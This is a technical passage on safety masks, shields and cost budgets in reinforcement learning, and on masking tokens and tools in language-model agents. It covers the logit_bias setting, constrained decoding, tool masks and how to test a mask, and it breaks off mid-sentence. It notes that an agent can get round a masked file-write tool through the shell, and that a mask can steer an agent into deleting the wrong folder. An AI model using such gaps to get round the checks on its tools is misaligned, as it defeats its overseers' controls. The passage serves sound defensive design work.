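Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of zero means that harm has probability zero. A CMDP with $d=0$ therefore imposes the same requirement as a hard prohibition. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) tested how close existing methods get to zero cost. They trained ten existing methods and their own on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robots, for 20 million steps with five seeds each. In the two tasks below, a robot has to reach goals while avoiding many hazards. TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, limits each update by KL divergence, and CUP corrects each update to fit the cost limit.

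| Method | Point Goal: episodes without a violation | Point Goal: reward | Car Goal: episodes without a violation | Car Goal: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 47% | 2.8 | 45% | 2.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 79% | 0.11 | 75% | 0.29 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.5 | 82% | −0.89 |
| CUP | 15% | 7.2 | 15% | 6.1 |
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 2.4 | 66% | 2.1 |

The safest method on both tasks, a variant of CPO, still had violations in more than 10% of episodes, and its rewards were below −2. Results were much better on an easier task, in which a hopping robot had to keep to a speed limit. CPO finished every episode of that task without a violation.

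Wagner and colleagues explain why these algorithms work badly with a limit of zero. Expected cost can never fall below zero, so a Lagrange multiplier can only rise. If it starts low, the policy is unsafe for a long time, and if it gets too high, it never comes down. When no permitted step satisfies the limit, CPO takes the step that reduces cost fastest and ignores reward. For example, an aisle might lead to a crossing where the robot sometimes fails to wait for people. The robot could reduce the cost either by learning to wait or by avoiding the aisle. In a small example of this kind, they show that CPO can never again make the robot more likely to enter the aisle, although entering and then waiting would be safe and earn more reward. Their own method requires each update to achieve only 75 per cent of the largest possible cost reduction, which leaves room to learn the better solution.

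Raising the cost limit to 15 did not solve the problem. The existing methods incurred the extra cost on the easier tasks and became much less safe, without obtaining substantially more reward.

None of these agents had a mask. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a more direct comparison, in six small environments with three runs each. The researchers raised the cost limit to 0.5 because PPO-Lagrangian and CPO seemed to struggle with lower limits. Within a million steps, PPO-Lagrangian converged in none of the environments, and CPO converged in two, much more slowly than a PPO agent with a shield. The comparison isn't quite even, because shields of this kind typically need an accurate model and the other two methods don't.

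Budget methods can do well when the budget is realistic. On the easiest level of *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents see their surroundings as images, two budget methods stayed within the default budget and earned higher rewards than any other method that stayed within it.

### What a budget can do that a mask cannot

A cost budget requires no model of the robot or its surroundings. If a warehouse robot sometimes scrapes the shelves on tight turns, a contact sensor can record each scrape, and the policy can learn which turns to avoid. Krasowski and colleagues consider such methods most promising where unsafe actions do no major damage. Wagner and colleagues give battery use as an example of a cost that suits a budget.

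A budget also lets a policy weigh small risks against each other over a whole episode. Suppose a route has two crossings, each with a 0.6 per cent risk of a bump. The first saves five steps and the second saves one. A mask with a risk threshold of 0.5 per cent blocks both, while a threshold of 0.6 per cent allows both, for a total risk of about 1.2 per cent. With a budget of 1 per cent, the best policy always uses the first crossing and uses the second on two trips out of three. A mask that treats each action separately cannot express that choice.

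### When the two coincide, and how they combine

In some problems the limit applies to every step. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues, 2024) defines a feasibility model $g(s,a)$ for this case. It equals 1 if action $a$ breaks no limit and is certain to keep the system in the largest closed safe set, and 0 otherwise.

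With a perfect $g$, the constrained problem becomes an ordinary one over the allowed actions. Any policy that uses only those actions satisfies the constraint, by the induction argument for closed safe sets. Conversely, a policy that satisfies the constraint never takes an action with $g=0$, because a violation would then be possible immediately or from some later state. The two problems therefore permit the same policies and have the same best return. A mask yields less reward than a budget only if the budget allows some harm, as in the difference between 0.35 and 0.40 at the walkway, or if the check rejects safe actions.

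For continuous actions, *Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions* (Theile et al., 2023) trains one network to turn arbitrary inputs into feasible actions and a second to choose those inputs. The first network learns only from the feasibility model. The paper notes that the agent still commits many violations while learning, but in the model instead of the real environment.

The group tested the method on a simulated seven-joint arm, with three runs per setting. The simulation ignores inertia and the arm can always stay where it is, so checking one step ahead was enough for a perfect model. The new method learned faster than Lagrangian PPO and reached a higher reward. The first network still proposed some infeasible actions, and the violations disappeared only when the researchers replaced these actions with "don't move". The second task used an aircraft that could not stop, and the model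 for it was only approximate. In this task, a Lagrangian agent learned to violate the constraints slightly less often but never learned to collect its targets.

The simplest way to combine the two is to mask actions that the check predicts will cause harm and limit the expected cost of any other harm. For example, a warehouse robot could have a mask against collisions and a limit on scraped shelves. Training should then use the masked probabilities in both the reward and cost gradients. The recorded cost includes only harm that gets past the mask, so the penalty on cost offers no protection if the mask fails. Wagner and colleagues recommend safeguards at deployment even with their own method.

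### ProSh: a shield on the distribution

An ordinary mask either allows the walkway or blocks it. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes ProSh, a shield that instead adjusts how often the policy may choose it. A critic estimates the lowest expected cost achievable after each action. If the policy's choices would exceed the remaining budget on average, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost.

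Take the robot that wants to use the walkway on 80 per cent of trips, at an expected cost of 0.04 against a budget of 0.01. The shield gives the detour a share $\mu$ of all choices and leaves the rest to the policy. Ignoring discounting,

$$\mu=\frac{0.04-0.01}{0.04-0}=0.75$$

The policy keeps a quarter of its walkway choices, so the walkway's probability falls to $0.25\times0.8=0.2$, the best value under this budget. The Lagrangian method needed many updates to reach this value, but the shield reaches it on the first trip, provided the critic already estimates the walkway's cost correctly as 0.05. The program then carries the remaining budget forward as part of the state. The remaining budget is 0.05 if the robot took the walkway and 0 if it took the detour, which averages 0.01.

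The guarantee depends on the critic's largest error $\Delta$ over all states and actions:

$$J_C\le d+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}$$

Here $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs, and the starting budget must be at least what the critic estimates is achievable. At $\gamma_c=0.99$ and an error of 0.01, the second term is 2, which is 200 times the budget of 0.01. To keep that term within the budget, the error must not exceed 0.00005 anywhere. (The paper states the bound three times with slightly different constants, which doesn't change the conclusion.) An agent cannot measure this error during training, because it includes errors on actions the agent has never tried. If the critic initially predicts that the walkway is harmless, the shield lets the robot use it freely.

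Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six Safety Gymnasium tasks with three seeds, limiting the average cost to 5 or 10. ProSh usually stayed below the limit, though in the two circling tasks it did so only after a few training steps. CPO and the Lagrangian methods exceeded the limit in most tasks. On the two goal tasks, ProSh earned less reward than CPO, and on one of them its cost exceeded the limit when the spread between runs was included. "Safe" in these tests means an acceptable average cost, so the results don't show that ProSh could replace a mask where even one violation is unacceptable.

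### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends on the type of action, the available model and how much harm is tolerable. If there is no reliable model and no harm is acceptable, none of the four methods in the table is enough. Training then has to stay in a simulator, and somebody has to build a reliable check before the system works near people.

| Method | Type of action | Model required | Tolerable harm |
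|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | a list short enough to check in full | a check that is right in every reachable state | none |
| Replacement | a list or continuous values | the same check for one action at a time, and a safe fallback | none |
| Projection | continuous values with a meaningful distance | the same check, in a form that an optimiser can solve quickly | none |
| Cost budget | a list or continuous values | none, but sensors must record the harm | minor harm, or harm in simulation only |

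## Masking tokens and tools in language models

A language model also chooses from a fixed list of actions. The actions are tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and the state is the text so far. At each step the program draws one token and adds it to the text. The arithmetic of masking is the same, but the vocabulary often has 100,000 tokens or more. A single token also matters much less than a step by the warehouse robot, which can hurt somebody, because a token usually has no effect until it is part of a finished sentence or command.

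### The logit-bias parameter

OpenAI lets its API customers apply an additive bias through a setting called `logit_bias`, which maps token IDs to values between −100 and 100. According to the API reference page *Create chat completion*, the service adds these values to the logits before sampling. Values between −1 and 1 make a token slightly more or less likely, −100 should ban it, and 100 should make it the only choice. An OpenAI help page says only that −100 blocks a token "in most cases". By the bound on residual probability, a banned token whose logit was 20 above the best allowed one would keep a probability of at most $e^{-80}$, or about $2\times10^{-35}$.

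Only differences between logits matter, so a bias of 100 on two tokens has the same effect as −100 on all the others. A developer who wants a yes-or-no answer can therefore apply the bias to just "yes" and "no". The request also needs a length limit of one token. Otherwise the model keeps writing "yes" and "no", because the end-of-answer token is effectively banned.

The bias is the same at every step of the answer, so it can't enforce a rule that depends on the text so far. For example, a closing bracket is wrong in the middle of a data record but necessary at the end.

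Many recent models don't support `logit_bias`. In May 2026, Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, listed it as unsupported for reasoning models in documentation covering models up to GPT-5.5. Older models such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o remain an option, and OpenAI's reference page still listed them without a shutdown date in October 2026. For GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, that page states only that parameter support can vary, particularly among newer reasoning models. A developer can test a model by banning the first token of an answer that is otherwise almost certain. An unchanged answer with no error message would be dangerous because the ban would have failed without warning.

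A model that accepts `logit_bias` may still not accept it in requests that use tools. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Sol handles requests with tools only through the newer Responses interface, while the reference page lists `logit_bias` under the older Chat Completions interface.

### Banning a token does not ban a meaning

OpenAI's help page shows how to keep the word "time" out of the continuation of "Once upon a". The developer has to ban two tokens, 2435 ("time") and 640 ("time" with a space in front). Capitalised forms are separate tokens, and the model can also spell the word from shorter tokens. Banning the token "ime" would stop some of those spellings, but it could also interfere with "crime" and "lime". Token numbers differ between vocabularies, so the same list might ban unrelated words on another model.

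Masking a token also makes the remaining tokens more likely. Suppose that after "Once upon a", the model gives "time" a probability of 0.95, "Time" 0.01, and all other tokens 0.04 combined. Banning "time" raises the probability of "Time" to 0.20. The alternatives that were already most likely gain the most probability, and these often express the same idea as the banned token.

A program that checks the text instead of the token numbers can block a particular phrase however the model divides it into tokens. It can't block the phrase's meaning, because the model can write "long ago" instead of "once upon a time". Blocking a meaning requires a check that can recognise it in a partly written sentence, and such a check makes mistakes that a list of token numbers does not.

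### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding computes a new mask for every token. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the loop as follows:

1. The program passes the text so far and the vocabulary to a component called a completion engine.
2. For each token, the engine checks whether the text with that token added would still satisfy the constraint.
3. The engine returns a list of ones and zeros, and the program sets the probability of every token marked 0 to zero.
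4. The program draws the next token from what remains and starts again.

The constraint is usually a grammar or a regular expression, which is a pattern for text. Simple patterns need only a state machine. Suppose a program accepts the commands "north" and "northwest", and the vocabulary consists of "north", "nor", "th", "west", "south" and an end marker:

| Text so far | Allowed tokens |
|---|---|
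| nothing | north, nor |
| nor | th |
| north | west, end marker |
| northwest | end marker |

The token "th" is allowed in only one state, which a fixed bias could not express. The engine must also never allow a token that leads to a dead end. *AdapTrack* (2025) formally defines a partial text as valid only if some complete valid text begins with it. This resembles the closed safe set, but one valid continuation is enough here because nobody else acts while the model writes.

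*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) lists XGrammar, SynCode and Outlines as engines that compute such masks. They track the parser's position in the grammar and work out which tokens fit the next symbols. To measure how much freedom the mask leaves, the paper adds up $\log_2$ of the number of allowed tokens at each step. Writing "north" and then the end marker scores 2 bits, one for each choice between two tokens. A score of zero means that the grammar allowed only one token at every step.

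Tokens often don't line up with the symbols of a grammar. A vocabulary may have one token for a closing quotation mark followed by a colon, which a grammar treats as two symbols. If the engine accepts only one symbol at a time, the model has to write them separately, although it may rarely have seen them split in training. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this mismatch can significantly reduce accuracy. The paper's engine, DOMINO, accepts tokens that span several symbols and does much of its computation in advance, so it adds little or no delay.

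The guarantee covers only the form of the output. *Decode-Time Grammars* states that its guarantee does not cover termination or whether a generated program does the right thing. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that constrained models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, and that smaller models do so more often. A length limit stops the repetition but leaves the output incomplete, so the receiving program still has to check for completeness.

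### Masking a short list of tools

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a web browser or a file editor, by writing a tool's name and arguments in a set format. A list of twenty tool names is much more like the robot's list of directions than like the vocabulary. The program runs only calls that match a name on the list, so a synonym for a masked name won't call the tool, and masking a set of names excludes exactly those tools.

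If `file_read` and `file_write` share their first token, banning that token removes both tools. To block only `file_write`, the engine must apply the mask at the first token where the names differ.

*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes how the agent Manus masks tools. A state machine determines which tools are available, and the program masks the token logits of the others. After a new message from the user, for example, the agent has to reply before it can use any tool. Browser tools all have names that start with `browser_`, and command-line tools start with `shell_`, so the program can restrict the agent to one group by writing the start of the call itself, including the prefix. This has the same effect as a mask that allows only one token at each of those positions. The model still completes the name, so the program must reject names that don't exist unless a mask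 also covers the rest of the name.

Ji gives two reasons not to delete unavailable tools from the model's instructions. First, tool definitions usually stand near the beginning of the text, so the service must reprocess everything after them when they change. At the prices Ji quotes for the model Claude Sonnet, stored input costs $0.30 per million tokens and new input costs $3. If 50,000 tokens follow the change, that input costs 15 cents on the next call instead of 1.5 cents, and a typical Manus task takes about 50 calls. Second, the history may still mention a deleted tool, which can lead the model to write invalid calls. Ji doesn't report how much masking improved the agent's results.

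OpenAI's interface offers a similar restriction through its `allowed_tools` setting. In "auto" mode the model can call any tool on a given list or write a message, while in "required" mode it must call at least one of the listed tools. Developers can also require the arguments to follow an exact schema, which defines the permitted fields and values, or supply a grammar for the input to a custom tool. These settings are better than `logit_bias` for restricting tools because developers specify tools and formats instead of token numbers.

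A tool list needs an entry for doing nothing. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that when a mask allows only ten tool names, the answer it is most likely to remove is the one that names no tool. An agent must then pick a tool even when none can do the task. To isolate the mask's effect, the study gives the model the same prompt under three conditions: 256 tokens to explain itself, a one-line limit, and a one-line limit with a mask that allows only the listed answers. Comparing only the first and third would attribute to the mask harm that may come from the lack of space.

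*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) studies how a mask that enforces the format of the final answer can suppress tool calls. If every reply must match that format from its first token, the mask disallows the token that opens a tool call, and the agent answers without calling a tool.

The larger limit for safety is that different tools can have the same effect, so preventing an effect requires restricting every tool that can produce it. According to Schmid's *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Manus shows the model about 20 core tools, including `bash`, a shell that runs typed commands and gives the agent access to many other functions. Masking `file_write` doesn't stop this agent from writing files, because it can also write them through the shell. The designer can mask the shell as well, but then the agent loses everything else that runs through it. The designer can instead limit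 what the shell can do, for instance by running it on a machine with read-only files.

### How step-by-step masking distorts the output

A correct mask can still change the relative probabilities of allowed outputs more than necessary. Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. Every continuation of B is allowed, but the allowed continuations of A have a combined probability of only 1 per cent. The mask permits both first tokens because each can lead to an allowed output. The model therefore still picks A 90 per cent of the time, and the mask then restricts it to the continuations that make up that 1 per cent.

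Now suppose the program lets the model write freely and keeps only complete outputs that are allowed. A leads to an allowed output with probability $0.9\times0.01=0.009$ and B with probability 0.1, so the share that starts with A is

$$\frac{0.009}{0.009+0.1}\approx0.08$$

Step-by-step masking therefore produces outputs starting with A about eleven times as often as the model's own preferences would justify.

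For the correct probabilities, let $g(s,t)$ be the chance that the model would reach an allowed output if it continued freely after text $s$ and token $t$. The probability of the next token should be

$$P^{\ast}(t\mid s)=\frac{P(t\mid s)\,g(s,t)}{\sum_{t'}P(t'\mid s)\,g(s,t')}$$

A mask replaces every positive $g$ with 1. This gives the right answer only if $g$ is the same for every allowed token, as *Stateful CARS* (2026) also notes. In the example, $g$ is 0.01 for A and 1 for B.

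The KL divergence measures the distortion. Masking adds $\log(1/\alpha)$ at a step where the allowed tokens have a combined probability of $\alpha$. If the token after A determines whether the output is allowed, the divergence is $\log 100=4.6$ after A and zero after B, or 4.1 on average. Keeping only allowed outputs gives $\log(1/0.109)=2.2$, the lowest possible for any method that never produces a disallowed output. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the extra divergence a projection tax that builds up over many steps. In its toy example, $\alpha$ was near zero for the early tokens and stayed below 0.53 throughout.

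*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which the model assigns 0 and 1 equal probability at each step before masking. The allowed outputs are strings of five binary digits, and a string that starts with 0 may contain only zeros. That leaves 17 strings, each of which should have a probability of 1/17. With a mask, the model starts with 0 half the time and must then write four more zeros, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2 and each of the other 16 strings gets 1/32.

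Distortion can affect safety even when every output is allowed. Suppose an agent has started a call that deletes a folder. It gives the folder "reports" a probability of 0.99 and "drafts" 0.01, but a rule protects "reports". The mask blocks "reports", so the agent deletes "drafts", which it would rarely have chosen otherwise. Cancelling the call would have been better, but the mask may not allow that once the agent has written the tool name. A policy trained with a mask can learn to avoid such situations because its returns include the results of forced choices, but a language model masked only after training has had no chance to learn this.

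### Correcting the distortion

The simplest correction is to generate whole outputs without a mask and discard the disallowed ones. The remaining outputs follow exactly the model's distribution conditioned on the output being allowed. Getting one allowed output takes about nine attempts on average in the A and B example, but a million if only one output in a million is allowed.

Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates $g$ from a bank of earlier samples. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* explains that computing $g$ exactly is infeasible because it requires a sum over all possible continuations. In the example, the program starts by assuming that $g$ is 1 for both tokens. After picking A once, it sets $g$ for A to 0.01, because 99 per cent of the probability after A lies on disallowed continuations. On the next attempt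 it picks A only 8 per cent of the time. Real grammars have far more branches, and the estimate stays too high for any branch that the samples haven't covered.

Gonzalez and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly revises a valid output. According to *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), the distribution of these outputs moves steadily closer to the correct one. Both methods use extra computation to reduce the error. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) accept some distortion in return for speed. On their tasks, they report results comparable to those of undistorted methods, with much less computation.

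In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, the model first writes a draft without a mask, then writes the constrained output with the draft in its context. The draft is meant to raise the model's probability on allowed tokens before the mask applies. This may also suit tool calls, since the model can choose an action, or choose none, before it has to use the required format.

A correction isn't always worth making. If the mask only fixes punctuation and the model would have written valid text anyway, $g$ is close to 1 everywhere and there is little to correct. The correction matters much more when the mask forbids most of what the model is likely to write.

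### Rules that depend on earlier tool calls

A grammar checks only the text, but many rules for agents depend on what the tools have returned. The same refund call may be allowed if a lookup shows that the parcel was lost, and forbidden if it shows that the parcel arrived.

*MENTOR* (2026) enforces such rules with a shield based on a game, much like those of Alshiekh and colleagues. A program tracks the agent's calls and their results through the game, and the current position determines which calls are unsafe. One sample rule, for a trip from Toronto to Chicago, requires the agent to check the distance before booking anything. Until it does, the shield disallows all booking tools.

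The token shield in *MENTOR* changes the next-token probabilities while the model writes the tool name and the arguments. For arguments, a solver (a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together) finds the unsafe values among the candidates. The shield then converts each blocked name or value into tokens in the model's call format, so it affects only tool calls. A second version, the prompt shield, leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives the model written feedback. It relies on the model following that feedback, which the experiments suggest is difficult for small models with public weights.

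The check is deterministic, but its input is not, because a separate language model, the labeler, turns the user's request, the calls and their outcomes into structured events. If the labeler reads the wrong city from a request, the shield enforces the correct rule on the wrong trip. The masks for image-based puzzles had the same problem, since they depended on a network that could misread the board.

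*Stateful CARS* combines rules of this kind with a correction for distortion. It keeps a bank of verified patterns of disallowed actions and applies them in every matching situation. New patterns enter the bank only after an attempt has ended, so the same exclusions apply throughout each attempt, which makes the calculated probabilities exact.

A diffusion language model starts with a block of blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order rather than from left to right. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) describes CoDA, which applies masking to such models. In one set-up, LLaDA 2 writes 256 tokens in blocks of 32, with 32 rounds per block. CoDA combines the tokens already fixed with the model's current guesses for the others and finds the parts that a policy covers. In those parts, it suppresses the logits of incompatible tokens before they are turned into probabilities.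 The model normally never changes a fixed token. If a later correction makes an earlier token invalid, CoDA blanks that position again for the model to refill, which ordinary step-by-step masking can't do.

### Robot foundation models

Robot foundation models are large networks that can carry out many different tasks. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) adds a safety rule to such a model while it runs. Engineers write the rule in signal temporal logic, which measures by how much a motion meets or breaks the rule. The method makes the smallest change to the model's action probabilities that reaches a required level of compliance, and the paper gives a formula for the solution.

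The general idea is easy to show with KL divergence as the measure of change. Write $\rho(a)$ for the margin by which action $a$ meets the rule, negative if it breaks it. If the average margin has to reach a given level, the smallest change is

$$q(a)\propto p(a)\,e^{\lambda\rho(a)}$$

This adds $\lambda\rho(a)$ to each logit, a bias that grows with the margin. Suppose a robot should keep at least half a metre from people. With probability 0.8 it takes a path that is 0.2 metres too close, and with probability 0.2 it takes one with 0.3 metres to spare. Raising the average margin to 0.2 metres requires a $\lambda$ of about 5.5, which swaps the two probabilities, so the robot still comes too close a fifth of the time. If the rule must hold for every action, the smallest change is an ordinary mask, which leaves only the second path. A designer therefore has to check whether "a required level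 of compliance" refers to an average or to each motion.

### Sampling masks in language-model training

Language model training also uses masks, for reasons unrelated to safety. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 90 per cent, and masks the rest. During reinforcement learning, this excludes very improbable tokens from the text the model trains on.

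An early example is NLPO, the method in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022). It takes the top-p mask from a copy of the policy updated only every set number of steps, so the mask doesn't change with every weight update.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an openly released model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a technique called Keep Sampling Mask. The training method, GRPO, is a relative of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same question and uses the same ratio of new to old probability. DeepSeek follows the same-mask rule for stored actions by saving the top-p masks during sampling and applying them again in training. Without the saved masks, if the kept tokens held exactly 0.9 of the probability, the ratio would start at 0.9 instead of 1. The report says combining top-p sampling with this technique kept the language of the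 answers consistent, but gives no figures for the effect.

Storage is a bigger problem here than for the robot. At one bit per token, a mask over a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 12.5 kilobytes, so the masks for an answer of 10,000 tokens take 125 megabytes. Storing only the IDs of the kept tokens usually takes much less space, because top-p sampling often leaves just a few.

The same report also uses the word "mask" for Off-Policy Sequence Masking, which doesn't restrict any action. This technique leaves an answer out of the policy update if the answer scored below its group's average and the current policy has moved too far from the one that generated it. It measures how far the policy has moved by averaging the logarithm of the old probability divided by the new one. Without the first technique's saved masks, a kept share of 0.9 would add $\log(1/0.9)$, about 0.11, to that average even if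 the weights were identical, and the program could discard answers when the policy hadn't changed.

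## Testing what a mask guarantees

Whether a mask restricts directions, tool names or tokens, its guarantee is conditional. The system never breaks the stated safety rule if:

1. every path to execution applies the mask;
2. the check never passes an unsafe action;
3. the allowed actions keep the system inside a closed safe set, so it never runs out of them;
4. the model behind the check covers everything the real system and its surroundings can do;
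5. the program reads the current state correctly and in time;
6. the system carries out the action that the program chose.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a shield's guarantees are always relative to a model of the world. If the model leaves out something that matters for safety, the shield can't protect against it.

The guarantee also covers only the rule as written. In a driving simulation in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, a state is unsafe if the car is within 5 metres of a pedestrian ahead and moving faster than 2 metres per second. A car that hits the pedestrian at exactly 2 metres per second doesn't break this rule, so tests should count collisions as well as rule breaches.

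### Paths that skip the mask

Evaluation code often omits the mask, so SB3-Contrib provides its own functions that users should use to evaluate masked models. Moving to parallel simulation can also cause problems, because the library's wrapper for adding a mask to an existing environment can't be used when the environments run in separate processes. Each environment then has to supply the mask itself.

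Random exploration needs its own mask. Gymnasium's sampling function accepts a mask or a list of probabilities, but not both, so a program that explores with its own probabilities has to set those of disallowed actions to zero. The library's test of whether an action belongs to the action space doesn't catch disallowed actions, because it checks only that the number is in range.

Fallback code is easy to overlook because it rarely runs. Suppose the warehouse robot returns to its charging station whenever the mask allows no actions, and the route crosses the walkway. The robot then enters the walkway without a mask after something has already gone wrong. An error handler that repeats the last action has a similar problem, because that action may no longer be safe.

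One test covers all these paths. In a simulator, the tester replaces the mask with one that allows only "stop" and raises the network's logits for all other actions by 1,000. The tester then runs the system in every mode, including training, evaluation, exploration, fallback, restart and remote control, and records the commands that reach the motors. Any command other than "stop" means that a path has no mask or that the bias is too weak. The final check before the motors should be off for the first run, because it would hide these faults, and on for the second.

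### Errors in the check and in the safe set

A single wrong entry, such as the missing square at the edge of the walkway, can make a check pass an unsafe action. Ordinary test drives may miss the error if the current policy seldom goes there. Because the guarantee is supposed to hold for every policy, the tester can train a second policy in the simulator under the same mask and reward it for breaking the rule. If it succeeds, the recorded episode shows where the gap is.

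For a finite list of states, a short separate program can also check the finished mask. It goes through the list once and confirms that no state on the list breaks the rule, that every state has at least one allowed action, and that every state that can follow an allowed action is also on the list. This program is simpler than the one that computed the mask, and somebody else should write it so that the two are less likely to share a mistake. For the vehicle approaching a wall at $x=5$, it would reject the one-step mask, which lets the vehicle reach $x=4$ at speed 2, where it allows no action.

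The end of an episode can hide the same fault. The guarantee that Krasowski and colleagues prove lasts until the end of the episode, and the last state of a finite episode must be safe but doesn't need to have a safe action available. The vehicle could therefore finish an episode at $x=4$ and speed 2. A simulator then resets, but a real vehicle would hit the wall one step later. Running the tests well past the length of a training episode reveals the fault.

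### When the model and the world differ

For a rule that only forbids bad states, the environment model must include every event that can happen. It may also include events that never happen, because these only make the mask stricter. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* proves this for systems that cannot fully observe their state, although one sentence of the paper states the condition the wrong way round. If the rule also requires the agent to be able to reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the transitions that are possible in reality. Otherwise the mask might allow an action because of a path to the goal that exists only in the model.

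Recorded data can reveal what the model leaves out. For each recorded step, a program checks whether the model allows the next recorded state, given the current state and action. If the water tank's level falls from 50 to 48 litres in one second, twice the outflow that the model allows, the model leaves something out, perhaps a leak.

The same comparison can run as an alarm during operation. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system can't break the rule until its surroundings have behaved in a way the model excludes. This doesn't guarantee any warning time, however, because a burst pipe could contradict the model and empty the tank in the same step.

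Other people and machines are the hardest part to model. If the model assumes that people move at up to 2 metres per second, it will be wrong when someone runs. Two robots can also cause a problem that neither mask covers. For example, if each is allowed to block half of a doorway, together they can block all of it. The simulator should therefore include people and robots that make the worst moves the model permits, and check that these never cause a violation. It should then add some that exceed the model's limits, and check that they trigger the alarm and the fallback.

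If the rule excuses collisions that other people make unavoidable, the test results should still list those collisions in a separate column, because they injure people just the same and the designer may be wrong about who could have avoided them.

The machine can also fail to carry out the chosen action exactly. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues describe a drone that flies between buildings in a south-westerly wind. When it chooses "north", it may end up one cell to the north-east, inside a building. A mask that checks only the intended cell would allow the move. Testers can find such errors by comparing each command with the measured movement. They need to repeat the comparison over the machine's lifetime, because brakes wear, whereas Krasowski and colleagues' framework assumes that the system's behaviour stays the same.

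### Old masks and hidden states

A correct mask can fail if it is applied one step late. At $x=0$ and speed 2, the vehicle may brake or keep its speed. Suppose it keeps its speed and reaches $x=2$, where it is only allowed to brake. If the program still uses the mask from $x=0$, the vehicle can keep its speed again and reach $x=4$ at speed 2, where it can no longer avoid the wall.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* describes a way to account for this. The shield stores the actions sent since the last known state, works out every state the system could now be in, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. In the driving simulation, a pedestrian can move 1 metre per half-second step, so after a three-step delay the shield has to account for a person being up to 3 metres closer than last observed.

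The paper measures the cost in a grid world where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it. Each figure is an average over 100 games of 2,000 steps:

| Delay the shield allows for | Treasures collected | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 step | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 steps | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 steps | 26.8 | 122.0 |

The robot collects 37 per cent fewer treasures when the mask allows for three steps of delay, so the designer has a reason to assume a shorter delay than the system has. To check the assumption, the system can log the age of the observation behind each mask when the motors respond, and use the fallback if that age exceeds the limit. The guarantee depends on the longest delay, so checking the average isn't enough. In the simulator, the tester can add delays up to the stated limit and confirm that no violation follows.

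The same approach applies when facts are hidden. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* gives the example of switching on a light, which is usually useful and safe but not during a gas leak. If the program can't rule out a leak, the mask has to disallow the switch. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) points out that the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of ambiguous observations. For example, ten blind corners that may or may not hide a person give 1,024 combinations.

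The test is to run the state estimator in a simulator, where the true state is known, with missing and corrupted sensor readings. The estimator passes only if its set of possible states always includes the true state. An estimator whose set includes the true state 99 per cent of the time fails, even if the misses caused no accidents.

### Harm from steps that are each allowed

A mask that checks each action separately can miss harm that builds up over many actions. Suppose a robot is waiting in front of a fire exit, and the mask allows it to wait another second because blocking the exit for one second does no harm. If the mask applies the same rule every second, the robot can block the exit for an hour without taking any action that the rule classifies as unsafe.

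The remedy is to include the history in the state. If the robot may block the exit for at most 30 seconds in any ten minutes, the state needs a record of when it stood there recently. The deletion algorithm can then work as usual, making the robot leave in time to stay within the limit. Limits on heat, noise, battery charge and the number of files an agent has deleted can be handled the same way. Language-model agents add another difficulty because they can often produce a forbidden effect by combining several permitted tools.

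Risk can accumulate in this way too. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues describe a task of four steps with two actions, of which A is safe and B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The rule says that the total probability of a bad state may not exceed 0.1, so the agent can afford to take B once. But a mask that asks at each step whether the rule would hold if the agent took B now and A from then on will allow B every time. An agent that always takes B reaches a bad state with probability

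$$1-0.9^4\approx 0.34$$

A mask that remembers whether the agent has already used B keeps the total at 0.1.

A log of single steps doesn't show such harm. The tester has to record statistics over whole episodes and working days, such as the longest time the exit was blocked, and should include them in the reward of the policy trained to find harmful behavior.

### What to log

Tests should first log how often the allowed set is empty. Each case is evidence that one of the six conditions has failed, even if nobody was hurt. In the pedestrian tests of *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, the system occasionally reached states with no allowed action, though the car never broke the safety rule. The paper attributes these states to rounding positions and speeds to a grid. The log should include the state, the fallback action and the outcome, because some software picks an action anyway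 without an error message. If engineers then relax the rule, they have changed the guarantee and need to record that too.

The second number is how many disallowed actions the system carried out. The program has to count these at the motors, checking each action against the mask for that moment. The count should be zero, but a zero doesn't show that the mask is right. If the mask wrongly allows the walkway, the robot can walk into people there without adding to the count. Contact sensors, near misses and incident reports provide independent evidence about the mask.

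The third number is the probability that the policy would have given to disallowed actions without the mask:

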